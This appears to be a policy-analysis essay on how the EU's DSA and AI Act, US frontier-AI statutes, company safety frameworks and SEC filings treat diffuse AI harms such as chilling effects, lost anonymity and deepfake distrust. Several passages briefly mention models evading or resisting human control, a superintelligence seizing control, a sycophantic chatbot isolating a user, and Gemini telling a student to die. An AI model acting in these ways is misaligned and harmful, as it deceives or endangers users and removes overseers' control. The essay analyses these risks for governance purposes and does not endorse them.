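Most false or inflammatory political speech is legal in Europe, so critics, including the US government, regard a duty to limit harm to civic discourse as a form of censorship. No official has to order a company to delete anything, but the company can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover if it does too little, so it will wonder which posts an official might object to.

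Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €3 billion. If hiding a category of disputed but lawful posts makes that fine 0.1 percentage points less likely, hiding them saves the company an expected €3 million. The people who wrote the posts lose some readers and may never find out why, so the remedy for one diffuse harm can cause another.

An EU official has already used a vague duty to put pressure on a company over speech that had not yet happened. In August 2024, hours before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton published a letter reminding Musk of X's duties under the DSA and warning about the amplification of harmful content. The Commission said that it had not agreed the letter's timing or wording, and Breton resigned the following month. X was not fined over the interview. The Commission's election guidelines also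 recommend making disinformation less prominent, much of which is lawful.

Defenders reply that the law counts harm to speech from safeguards as well as from the platforms themselves. Freedom of expression is on Article 34's list, and PPC Land's *Systemic risk* explains that companies must consider how their safeguards affect fundamental rights, because removing too much also counts as a risk. The regulators' board has also written that over-moderation "may negatively affect civic discourse", in a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*. Many safeguards, such as removing networks of fake accounts, also don't depend on anyone's opinions.

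These protections help only if companies believe that regulators will enforce them. The Commission could make enforcement more credible by demanding figures on lawful political posts that companies wrongly removed, as well as on harmful posts they left up. Companies already have to report how often they reverse their decisions after a complaint. The objection is also much weaker against the duty to assess risks than against the duty to reduce them, since a platform can survey its users' trust in recordings without hiding any posts.

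American politics pushes companies in the opposite direction. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) describes the 2025 reports as written with American politics in mind. According to dig.watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*, LinkedIn removed references to its earlier civic integrity commitments, while TikTok expanded its section on elections. A company can change how it describes a risk to suit a government even when the risk hasn't changed.

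### The AI Act and the people a system affects

Article 27 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. Companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same.

The assessor describes how the organisation will use the system, for how long and how often. She lists the categories of people and groups it is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. She also describes how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The organisation sends the results to a national regulator.

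Suppose a town wants to use AI to flag possible benefit fraud. The assessment would cover claimants whom the software might wrongly accuse, and groups such as single mothers whom it might accuse more often. In Smuha's terms, those are individual and collective harms. Everyone in the town also has an interest in officials being able to explain their decisions, but the assessment form has no obvious place for that interest.

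Article 27 is still broader than a DPIA in one useful way, because it starts with the people a system affects rather than those whose data it uses. A conscientious assessor could include people who are entitled to benefits but don't apply because they fear a false accusation. But the article does not require her to look for them, and they would be easy to overlook.

The Act's rules on live facial recognition are stricter. In the few situations where EU police may use it in public, they must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and consider the "seriousness, probability and scale" of the consequences for everyone concerned. The word "scale" suggests that the number of people scanned should count, which it did not in *Bridges*.

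### Systemic risk from AI models

The AI Act has its own definition of systemic risk for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be capable of spreading widely through products that other companies build on the models. The law presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

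The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced models excludes many diffuse harms, even though the phrase "society as a whole" seems broad enough to include them. For example, a cheap image generator can produce a convincing fake of a politician, so the resulting doubt about genuine recordings doesn't obviously come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, even if those models contribute to it.

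A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show another way that they meet the law's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

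Developers only have to consider whether other risks might be systemic. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. A developer that reasonably concludes that its model poses no systemic risk to democratic processes can end its assessment of that risk without running any tests.

The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers part of the gap, because it includes distorting the beliefs of large populations through persuasion or deception. It would cover a chatbot that persuaded thousands of people not to vote, but probably not a model that frightened people into silence by letting officials read everyone's posts cheaply, because nobody is being persuaded or deceived.

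There are good reasons to keep the list short. A developer can test in a laboratory whether its model helps someone make a pathogen, but not whether the model will reduce trust in the courts, because that depends on what thousands of customers do with it. Still, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) advises developers to keep track of important risks even when nobody can measure them yet. This voluntary guidance lists damage to "societal trust or democratic processes" alongside weapons.

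The two EU laws can impose different duties for the same product. OpenAI may only need to consider risks to democratic processes under the Code, but now that ChatGPT has been designated under the DSA, OpenAI must assess the service's effects on civic discourse and elections. The first assessment is due four months after designation, around December 2026.

The EU has also postponed some of these duties.

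| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessments by the largest platforms (DSA) | Since August 2023 for the first services designated |
| Assessments before police use live facial recognition (AI Act) | Since February 2025 |
| Systemic risk assessments for the most advanced AI models (AI Act) | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
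| Fundamental rights impact assessments under Article 27 (AI Act) | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |

### Who can complain about a poor assessment

A user who thinks a platform's risk assessment is poor can complain to the regulator in her own country, directly or through an organisation acting for her. She doesn't have to show that the platform harmed her, whereas the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because they couldn't show injury to themselves. The Commission drew on complaints from Ireland, Austria and the Czech Republic in its case against Meta over scam advertisements. But only the Commission can enforce Article 34, and a complaint does not oblige it to open a case.

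Peers writes that courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA. The DSA does let users seek compensation, but only for damage or loss they have suffered, so small harms remain difficult to address this way.

Consumer organisations may have a better chance. Under a separate EU law on representative actions, an approved organisation can ask a court to stop a breach of the DSA that harms consumers' collective interests, without proving that any individual lost anything. This suits diffuse harms well. However, a court might decide that people have an interest in fair elections as citizens rather than as consumers.

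Researchers can supply the evidence that complainants lack. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have been able to request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, found that researchers' main difficulties were practical, and that they could identify possible risks despite the vague definitions. The Commission has shown some willingness to protect such work. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. One breach, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, was that X's advertising archive was too unreliable for researchers to use.

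The Commission has been less open with the documents it holds. It refused to release a platform's risk assessment on the presumption that such reports are confidential. The European Ombudsman found that this was maladministration and recommended that the Commission examine the document individually and disclose as much of it as possible.

Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national regulator, again without showing personal harm. When Article 27 takes effect, most public bodies will have to put a summary of their assessments in a public database, though the police and immigration authorities will not have to. An insurer's assessment will go only to the regulator, so the insurer's customers will struggle to know whether they have grounds to complain.

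The right to complain about AI models is more restricted. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a systemic risk. A voter who thinks a developer has overlooked a danger to elections can write to the office, but the Act gives her no formal right to complain.

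## US frontier AI laws and company safety frameworks

The EU's AI Act covers some risks to "the society as a whole". The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced AI models define risk much more narrowly. They do not require a developer to assess a danger to elections unless it could also kill or seriously injure dozens of people or destroy a great deal of property.

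### What counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a significant part in causing "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or property damage of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

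- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York started with a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered "critical harm", which could build up over several incidents but still had to come from a weapon or from a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), matches California's almost word for word.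 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition in Illinois's SB 315 "virtually identical" too. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | People killed or seriously injured | Damage to property | Single incident required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York), original | 100 or more | $1 billion or more | No |
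| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes |

New York's amendment therefore widened the definition in one way and narrowed it in another. Suppose a model acting on its own cheats 2 million people out of $600 each. The $1.2 billion total would probably have been a critical harm under the original act. Under the amended act, the state would have to show that the 2 million thefts were a single incident. It might succeed if one instruction had caused them all, since the law does not define "incident". If the model had cheated people in separate conversations over a year, the largest incident might be a loss of only $600.

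### Three diffuse harms and one definition

The three diffuse harms all fall outside California's definition. The first is that noncitizens delete posts because they think officials are using AI to read them. Even if that AI is a frontier model, this foreseeable effect does not count as "death" or "serious injury", because deleting a post does not physically hurt anyone. It also does not meet the "property" threshold, because although the union member who did not report wage theft may have lost money, it would take a huge number of such losses to reach $1 billion. SB 53 also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the unions and the government are disputing whether this monitoring is lawful.

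Loss of anonymity comes a little closer to meeting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law counts intangible property, so a lawyer could argue that people own their personal information. If each of California's roughly 39 million residents lost anonymity worth $30, the total would be about $1.17 billion, above the law's $1 billion threshold. But the law requires the loss to arise from a "single incident", and this loss comes from millions of separate searches. The law also requires the model to do one of a list of specific things, such as helping to make a weapon or acting without meaningful human oversight. A stalker who asks a model to identify a woman is not making a weapon, and he is directing the model himself.

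The term "frontier model" may exclude deepfakes, since a program that only makes videos may be too specialised or need too little computing power to train. If a general-purpose model made the fakes, the resulting distrust would not meet the "death", "serious injury" or "property" criteria, just as the deleted posts did not. If a fake video started a riot in which 60 people died, that single incident would involve enough deaths, but it would probably still fall outside the definition if a person had asked for the video. The law therefore leaves out some harms with many identifiable victims as well as diffuse ones.

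The same definition limits SB 53's whistleblower protection, which covers employees responsible for safety who report either a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. An employee who found that a chatbot was making people distrust accurate news would have to rely on other laws for protection. SB 53 does recognise one chilling effect, because a judge asked to stop a company retaliating against an employee must consider how the retaliation might discourage her colleagues from using their rights.

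### What companies track

Companies can assess more than the state laws require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for dangerous capabilities, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is hundreds of times California's dollar threshold.

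The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow loss of trust would be hard to classify as immediate or irreversible, and the studies of deepfakes show that it would also be hard to measure.

Persuasion was one of four categories that OpenAI tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023. In 2024, OpenAI rated its model GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three. It dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

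OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and rejects it, pointing out that the old framework's highest level of danger was a model able to persuade "almost anyone" to act against their own natural interest. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, since such a model could obviously cause severe harm. OpenAI's explanation is more plausible for a model only as persuasive as a good advertisement.

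In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, so persuasion returned under that name. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets out three levels of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of the other risks, while its method for manipulation is still at an early stage.

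OpenAI argues that monitoring a model after release is often a better defence against manipulation than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on fake accounts and an audience that a laboratory test would lack. But monitoring mainly finds the people running a campaign, and does not measure whether the audience has become more suspicious of everything else.

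In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, similar to OpenAI's figures. It wrote in its 2024 policy that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. The framework it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic still has to assess manipulation under the EU's Code, which it signed.

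Google DeepMind went further than either in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework also covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and models that might resist human control. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind requires the resulting harm to be on a "severe scale", which it does not express in deaths or dollars.

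Even this threshold would probably miss the liar's dividend, since a politician does not need a manipulative model to dismiss a true recording.

These policies change often. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the Preparedness Framework was coming, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the framework in September.

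### Harms that build up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in a 2025 paper that AI could threaten humanity in two ways. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until it collapses after a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh imagined a future in which manipulation, surveillance, distrust, insecurity and economic disruption make one another worse. A company that assessed each disruption separately might find all of them tolerable and miss their combined effect.

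The scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Nobody knows how much distrust a democracy can absorb, whereas scientists can measure how much fertiliser a river can take, and a writer could fit almost any social problem into a story that ends in collapse. The focus on threats to humanity also leaves out harms that matter even if civilisation survives, such as people no longer going to demonstrations.

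Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a more modest claim in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. Their Trajectory Neglect Thesis holds that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of AI use when they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs or identifiable incidents. For example, a chatbot might repeatedly agree with a man that his friends are untrustworthy. Each reply could be kind and reasonable, and a reviewer checking them one by one would approve them all, yet after six months the man might have stopped spending time with anyone.

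Whether small effects like these matter depends on how long they last. Suppose each conversation makes the man 0.1 percent less likely to ask a friend for a second opinion. If the effect is permanent, after 500 conversations he is about 39 percent less likely to ask, since 0.999⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.61. But if half the accumulated effect wears off before each new conversation, the total never exceeds 0.2 percent. Some effects of deepfakes did seem to wear off, including most of the ill feeling towards politicians after fact-checks and newspaper readers' worry about AI fakes.

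The paper's evidence is suggestive but limited. Li and colleagues cite research showing that social media users who received approval for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. They also describe a 2026 study in which three weeks of conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. However, a four-week randomised trial found no significant effects from the kinds of chatbot use it assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy.

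Most of this research is about harm to AI users, so it is only indirect evidence about harm to people who are watched or who hear about deepfakes. Li and colleagues give good reasons to expect diffuse harms to be neglected, such as the difficulty of proving what caused a gradual change, but they do not measure how much attention different risks receive. The phrase "single incident" in three state laws is better evidence for their thesis than most of the studies they cite.

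As a remedy, they propose studying people over time and testing a model across many conversations. They acknowledge that a company looking for slow harms may need to keep and analyse intimate conversations. This could have a chilling effect of its own, since some users would presumably stop asking sensitive questions if they knew about it.

### The case for narrow thresholds

The best argument for a narrow definition is that inspectors can check whether a company has complied. They can ask whether a developer tested its model's ability to help someone make a pathogen, who ran the test and what the result was. If a law required developers to assess every effect on public trust, many would probably produce an unexplained rating like TikTok's "Medium". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which imposes the narrower duty, provides for yearly independent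 audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor can judge whether a company followed its own procedure for weapons risks, but could hardly certify a prediction about civic life.

A narrow definition also directs scarce effort to irreversible harm. Few people can test a model's knowledge of virology, and a released pathogen cannot be recalled, whereas a city can take down its surveillance cameras. This argument is strong for weapons, but the state laws do not follow it consistently. They count $1 billion of property damage, much of which insurers could reimburse, but not the unmasking of an anonymous writer, which is often permanent.

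Supporters can add that other laws cover the remaining harms. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts SB 53's purpose with more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals address bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The frontier laws leave those rules in place. The New York law's duties are "cumulative with any other duties", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), and California's law has a similar clause.

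This division of labour works for only some diffuse harms. Illinois's biometric law gave its residents a strong claim against Clearview, while people in most other states had a speculative one. Consumer protection law can apply to a company that lies about its chatbot, but it is poorly suited to stopping a government agency from frightening people into silence. No existing law clearly covers the liar's dividend, and a law that did would be hard to write without also punishing honest mistakes about whether a video is real.

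States could keep the narrow thresholds and still require developers to list the serious harms they decided not to assess, with a reason for each. The voluntary guidance by Barrett and colleagues already includes a similar step, documenting risks that a developer will not or cannot measure. An auditor could easily check that the list exists, and readers could see when a company removed a risk from its assessments, as OpenAI did with persuasion.

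California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not require the department to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

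## AI incidents and what companies disclose

A company whose shares trade in the United States must warn investors about its material risks in public filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it can be liable if those filings are misleading. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. US securities law sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to be material. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these filings to test whether companies had warned about the kinds of harm their AI systems went on to cause. They matched 9,001 AI incidents to 18,229 filings by 328 companies.

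### Matching incidents to warnings

The incidents ran from January 2016 to September 2026 and came from three public databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository, and a monitor run by the OECD. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each record and the news articles it cited. It identified which organisations provided or used the AI system, who was harmed, and which of 24 risk types the harm belonged to. The types come from the MIT AI Risk Repository and include discrimination and loss of privacy. The model then labelled passages about AI in the filings' risk sections with the same 24 types.

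A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents, and a person coded 100 incidents and 100 passages. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two coders would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 92 percent of cases and chance alone would give 20 percent, kappa is 0.90. Kappa between the main model and the person was 0.92 on incidents and 0.89 on passages. Between the two models, it was 0.88 to 0.90 on risk type but as low as 0.66 on who had deployed the system. The human check is better evidence because two models from one developer may make the same mistakes, but it was small. If social harms were as common among its 100 incidents as in the final sample, the person checked only about nine cases of social harm.

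Only 2,230 incidents involved a company that files with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings before and after the incident. The researchers sorted those 1,901 incidents into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Risk type disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed at the next filing? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
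| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, disclosed that type of risk in its filings before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, but Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type in either filing.

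An incident can count as "covered" even if the company's earlier warning was general. In August 2018 Microsoft warned that datasets might "contain biased information". This counted as covering a finding three months later that its software read more negative emotions in the faces of Black basketball players than of white ones. When two AI models checked 94 covered incidents, each classified the passage as describing the right kind of harm in 89 of them, but almost half of those matches relied on a general sentence. A company could therefore get all its future incidents of one type counted as covered by adding a sentence to its filings, without making anything safer.

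### System failures and social system harms

Allmendinger and colleagues grouped some of the risk types into system failures and social system harms. In system failures, AI makes errors, breaks down or is attacked, as in a crash involving driver-assistance software. Social system harms damage the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies disclosed the risk types of 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of social system harms (4 of 169 incidents).

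Distrust of genuine recordings would probably count as damage to the information ecosystem, a category in which companies missed all 65 incidents. Surveillance that frightens people into silence falls under the same risk type as disinformation, and companies missed 62 of the 64 incidents of that type. A loss of anonymity is harder to place because a coder might put it with surveillance or under privacy, where companies missed somewhat more than half.

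*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual SEC filings rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024, though the mentions were often generic. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) also found a rapid rise in UK annual reports. In the incident data, the share of system failures that companies missed fell from 61 percent in 2016–19 to 19 percent in 2024–26, while the share of social system harms they missed fell only from 99 percent before 2024 to 96 percent since.

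Companies rarely seem to begin disclosing an AI risk in response to their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times a company began disclosing a new risk type. Only 6 percent came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Of all 972, 94 percent came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT.

A company that lists many risks will match many incidents by chance. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. With shuffled types, companies would have disclosed the risk types of 54 percent of system failures and 29 percent of social system harms in advance. The real figures were 62 and 1 percent. So companies anticipated system failures only a little more often than they would have by chance, but social system harms far less often. The gap also appears within single companies.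 Alphabet had disclosed the risk types of 66 percent of its system failures in advance, and of none of its social system harms.

### Who can make the company pay

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. A person who suffers discrimination can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, and investors care about that. Social system harms fall on the public as a whole, so they rarely give any individual a legal claim. If this is right, standing rules that keep diffuse harms out of court also give companies less reason to mention those harms to investors, because the companies have no lawsuit to fear.

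The lack of an identifiable victim cannot be the only reason companies miss social system harms. Only 63 of the 169 such harms affected society as a whole, and companies also missed nearly all of the rest, which had more specific victims. The victims' lack of a legal claim may be a better explanation. Victims of deepfake scam advertisements are easy to identify, but companies missed 42 percent of fraud incidents, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post. The researchers could not settle the question because they observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost the companies.

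Whether a company discloses a harm also depends on the company's size. If a court made the supplier of the hypothetical camera network pay for all $4.5 million a year of lost anonymity, a supplier with a yearly profit of $20 million would lose more than a fifth of it, and its investors would want to know. The same payment would take 0.0045 percent of a $100 billion profit. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76 percent of the matched incidents, so even full liability might leave many small harms out of the filings.

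In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) asked the stricter question of whether companies disclosed the incident itself. They followed 307 incidents at 21 US companies for 12 months. Companies specifically described four and reported a related legal consequence of three more. These disclosures mostly concerned money and formal legal trouble, including losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. Severe incidents were not clearly more likely to be disclosed, though seven cases are too few to tell. Both studies use the AI Incident Database, so they overlap, but both found that companies rarely report their own incidents. In Allmendinger and colleagues' larger sample, companies did so for 33 of 1,901 incidents.

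### How much depends on the categories

The 2 percent figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the harms. They repeated the match with the repository's seven broad domains, and then counted an incident as disclosed if the company had mentioned any AI harm at all.

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
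| Same domain (7) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

With seven domains, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers counts as disclosing damage to the information ecosystem. The researchers prefer the finer match because it separates the two. That is reasonable, since a warning about wrong answers does not cover the risk that people may stop believing true ones. But the difference between the two groups shrinks from 65 percentage points to 25 and then to 13. It is safe to conclude that companies disclose social system harms less often, but not that the gap is always as wide as 67% to 2%.

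### Harms that never become incidents

All these figures are based on recorded incidents. The AIAAIC repository defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The OECD's current definition is broader and includes a series of events and violations of human rights. But when a person gradually stops posting about politics, there is no event to record under either definition unless someone notices.

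*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how the editors of the AI Incident Database received at least nine reports of Israeli security forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints, but did not enter them as an incident because they were waiting for a known case of misidentification. Under that standard, correctly identifying the same Palestinian every morning would not have counted as an incident. The editors recognised that the system's mere existence might affect people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination, and proposed a second category, "issues", for harms that have yet to occur or be detected. This category would have kept the reports in the database, but it treats the loss of anonymity as something that has not happened yet.

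Editors of the AI Incident Database record harms to society when these are reported. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, call such incidents perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare, since the effect may be impossible to observe in any one person. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, add that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which leaves detection to the people affected. Those people are unlikely to report a system they never noticed, such as a camera in a square.

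Incident databases built on news reports contain too many dramatic events and too few chronic or diffuse ones, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges the same bias against slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot.

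Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting from a precise question instead of a collection of reports. For police cameras, the question might be how many Londoners stay away from marches each year because of them. An analyst would estimate the harm and the number of people exposed separately, then compare two periods to see whether the harm per person exposed was rising. If the plausible estimates differed by a factor of more than 100, the analyst would decline to give one. This would probably happen for most chilling effects today, and declining is more honest than reporting zero harm.

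The finding that companies missed half of the incidents depends on which incidents the databases leave out. If the databases recorded only a tenth of social system harms, and companies disclosed the unrecorded ones at the same low rate as the recorded ones, the missed share would rise from 50 to 71 percent. If the databases instead recorded only a tenth of system failures, the missed share would fall to 37 percent. The comparison between the two kinds of harm is more reliable because it does not depend on how many of each the databases contain.

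The sample also excludes companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Malicious uses of AI, the domain that includes disinformation and surveillance, made up 43 percent of all incidents but only 8 percent of the matched ones, largely because the records often don't include a company's name.

### What companies and the public mention

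A company may study a harm carefully and still leave it out of its securities filings because the harm does not threaten profits. Meta, for example, must assess risks to civic discourse for the EU whatever it tells American investors. A useful comparison is therefore *Unmitigated?*, in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports, ethics principles and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for the same 24 risks.

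Among the 100 largest companies, 41 percent acknowledged discrimination, 26 percent loss of privacy, and 12 percent disinformation and political influence. None acknowledged the loss of a shared sense of reality or the concentration of power, although experts had rated concentration of power among the five most severe risks. About a third acknowledged no AI risk, and the researchers estimate that 62 percent of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none. Companies say little even where they are free to address anyone, so the investor's point of view is not the only reason for their silence. A company may still manage a risk well without mentioning it in public.

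Members of the public mention some society-wide harms more readily than companies do. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans. Of the answers about generative AI's impact in general, 13 percent mentioned job losses and 12 percent environmental damage. Only 3 percent of the 100 largest companies acknowledged inequality or unemployment anywhere in their documents, though 16 percent acknowledged environmental harm.

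People's answers changed when the researchers described a specific situation. Someone who read about an AI recipe that put nuts in a meal for an allergic friend thought of physical injury. This suggests that concrete incidents draw attention to individual victims. People also seldom mentioned how developers collect data, so public concern is an unreliable guide to lost anonymity. The participants were unusually familiar with AI, as about 85 percent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of US adults in a Pew survey.

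### Financial and double materiality

The SEC uses a test of financial materiality, so a company reports what matters to its investors. Impact materiality covers what the company does to other people, even if those effects never cost it money. Requiring both is called double materiality.

Supporters of financial materiality argue that serious harms eventually lead to fines, lawsuits or lost customers for the company, so investors will hear of them. The test is also reasonably clear for companies to apply. A broader duty might make disclosures longer but less informative, as seems to have happened with cybersecurity. Companies that disclosed security risks used to be more likely to suffer later breaches, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks whether or not they were exposed to them.

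The argument for double materiality, under which companies report their effects on society as well as risks to their own finances, is that some harms never affect the company financially. A company that makes everyone slightly less willing to believe a true recording may lose nothing by it. Disclosure can also change behaviour without a fine. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and when Britain required listed companies to report their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to European competitors. But distrust is harder to count than injuries or tonnes of carbon.

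Double materiality might also reproduce part of the gap. The EU's sustainability reporting standards already require it, but none of their ten topics specifically addresses AI. Companies reporting under such rules have treated harm to surrounding communities as material less often than harm to workers or customers. Saeri and colleagues would leave companies less choice by having all large companies report on a short list of risks, plus others that depend on their industry and their role in AI.

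Allmendinger and colleagues support double materiality, but suggest that public authorities could also make harms to the public expensive enough to count as financial risks. Illinois's biometric law had something like this effect. Few Facebook users would have sued over their own small loss, but the company shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement under the law. The power to fine may not be enough by itself. By the start of 2024, the EU could fine the largest platforms for ignoring risks to civic discourse, yet companies missed 67 of the 70 social system harms recorded since then, though some of those incidents may have involved services that the EU law does not cover. The European Commission's largest fines under that law have concerned goods sold online, so a platform's lawyers could reasonably tell investors that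 damage to public debate has not yet cost platforms much.
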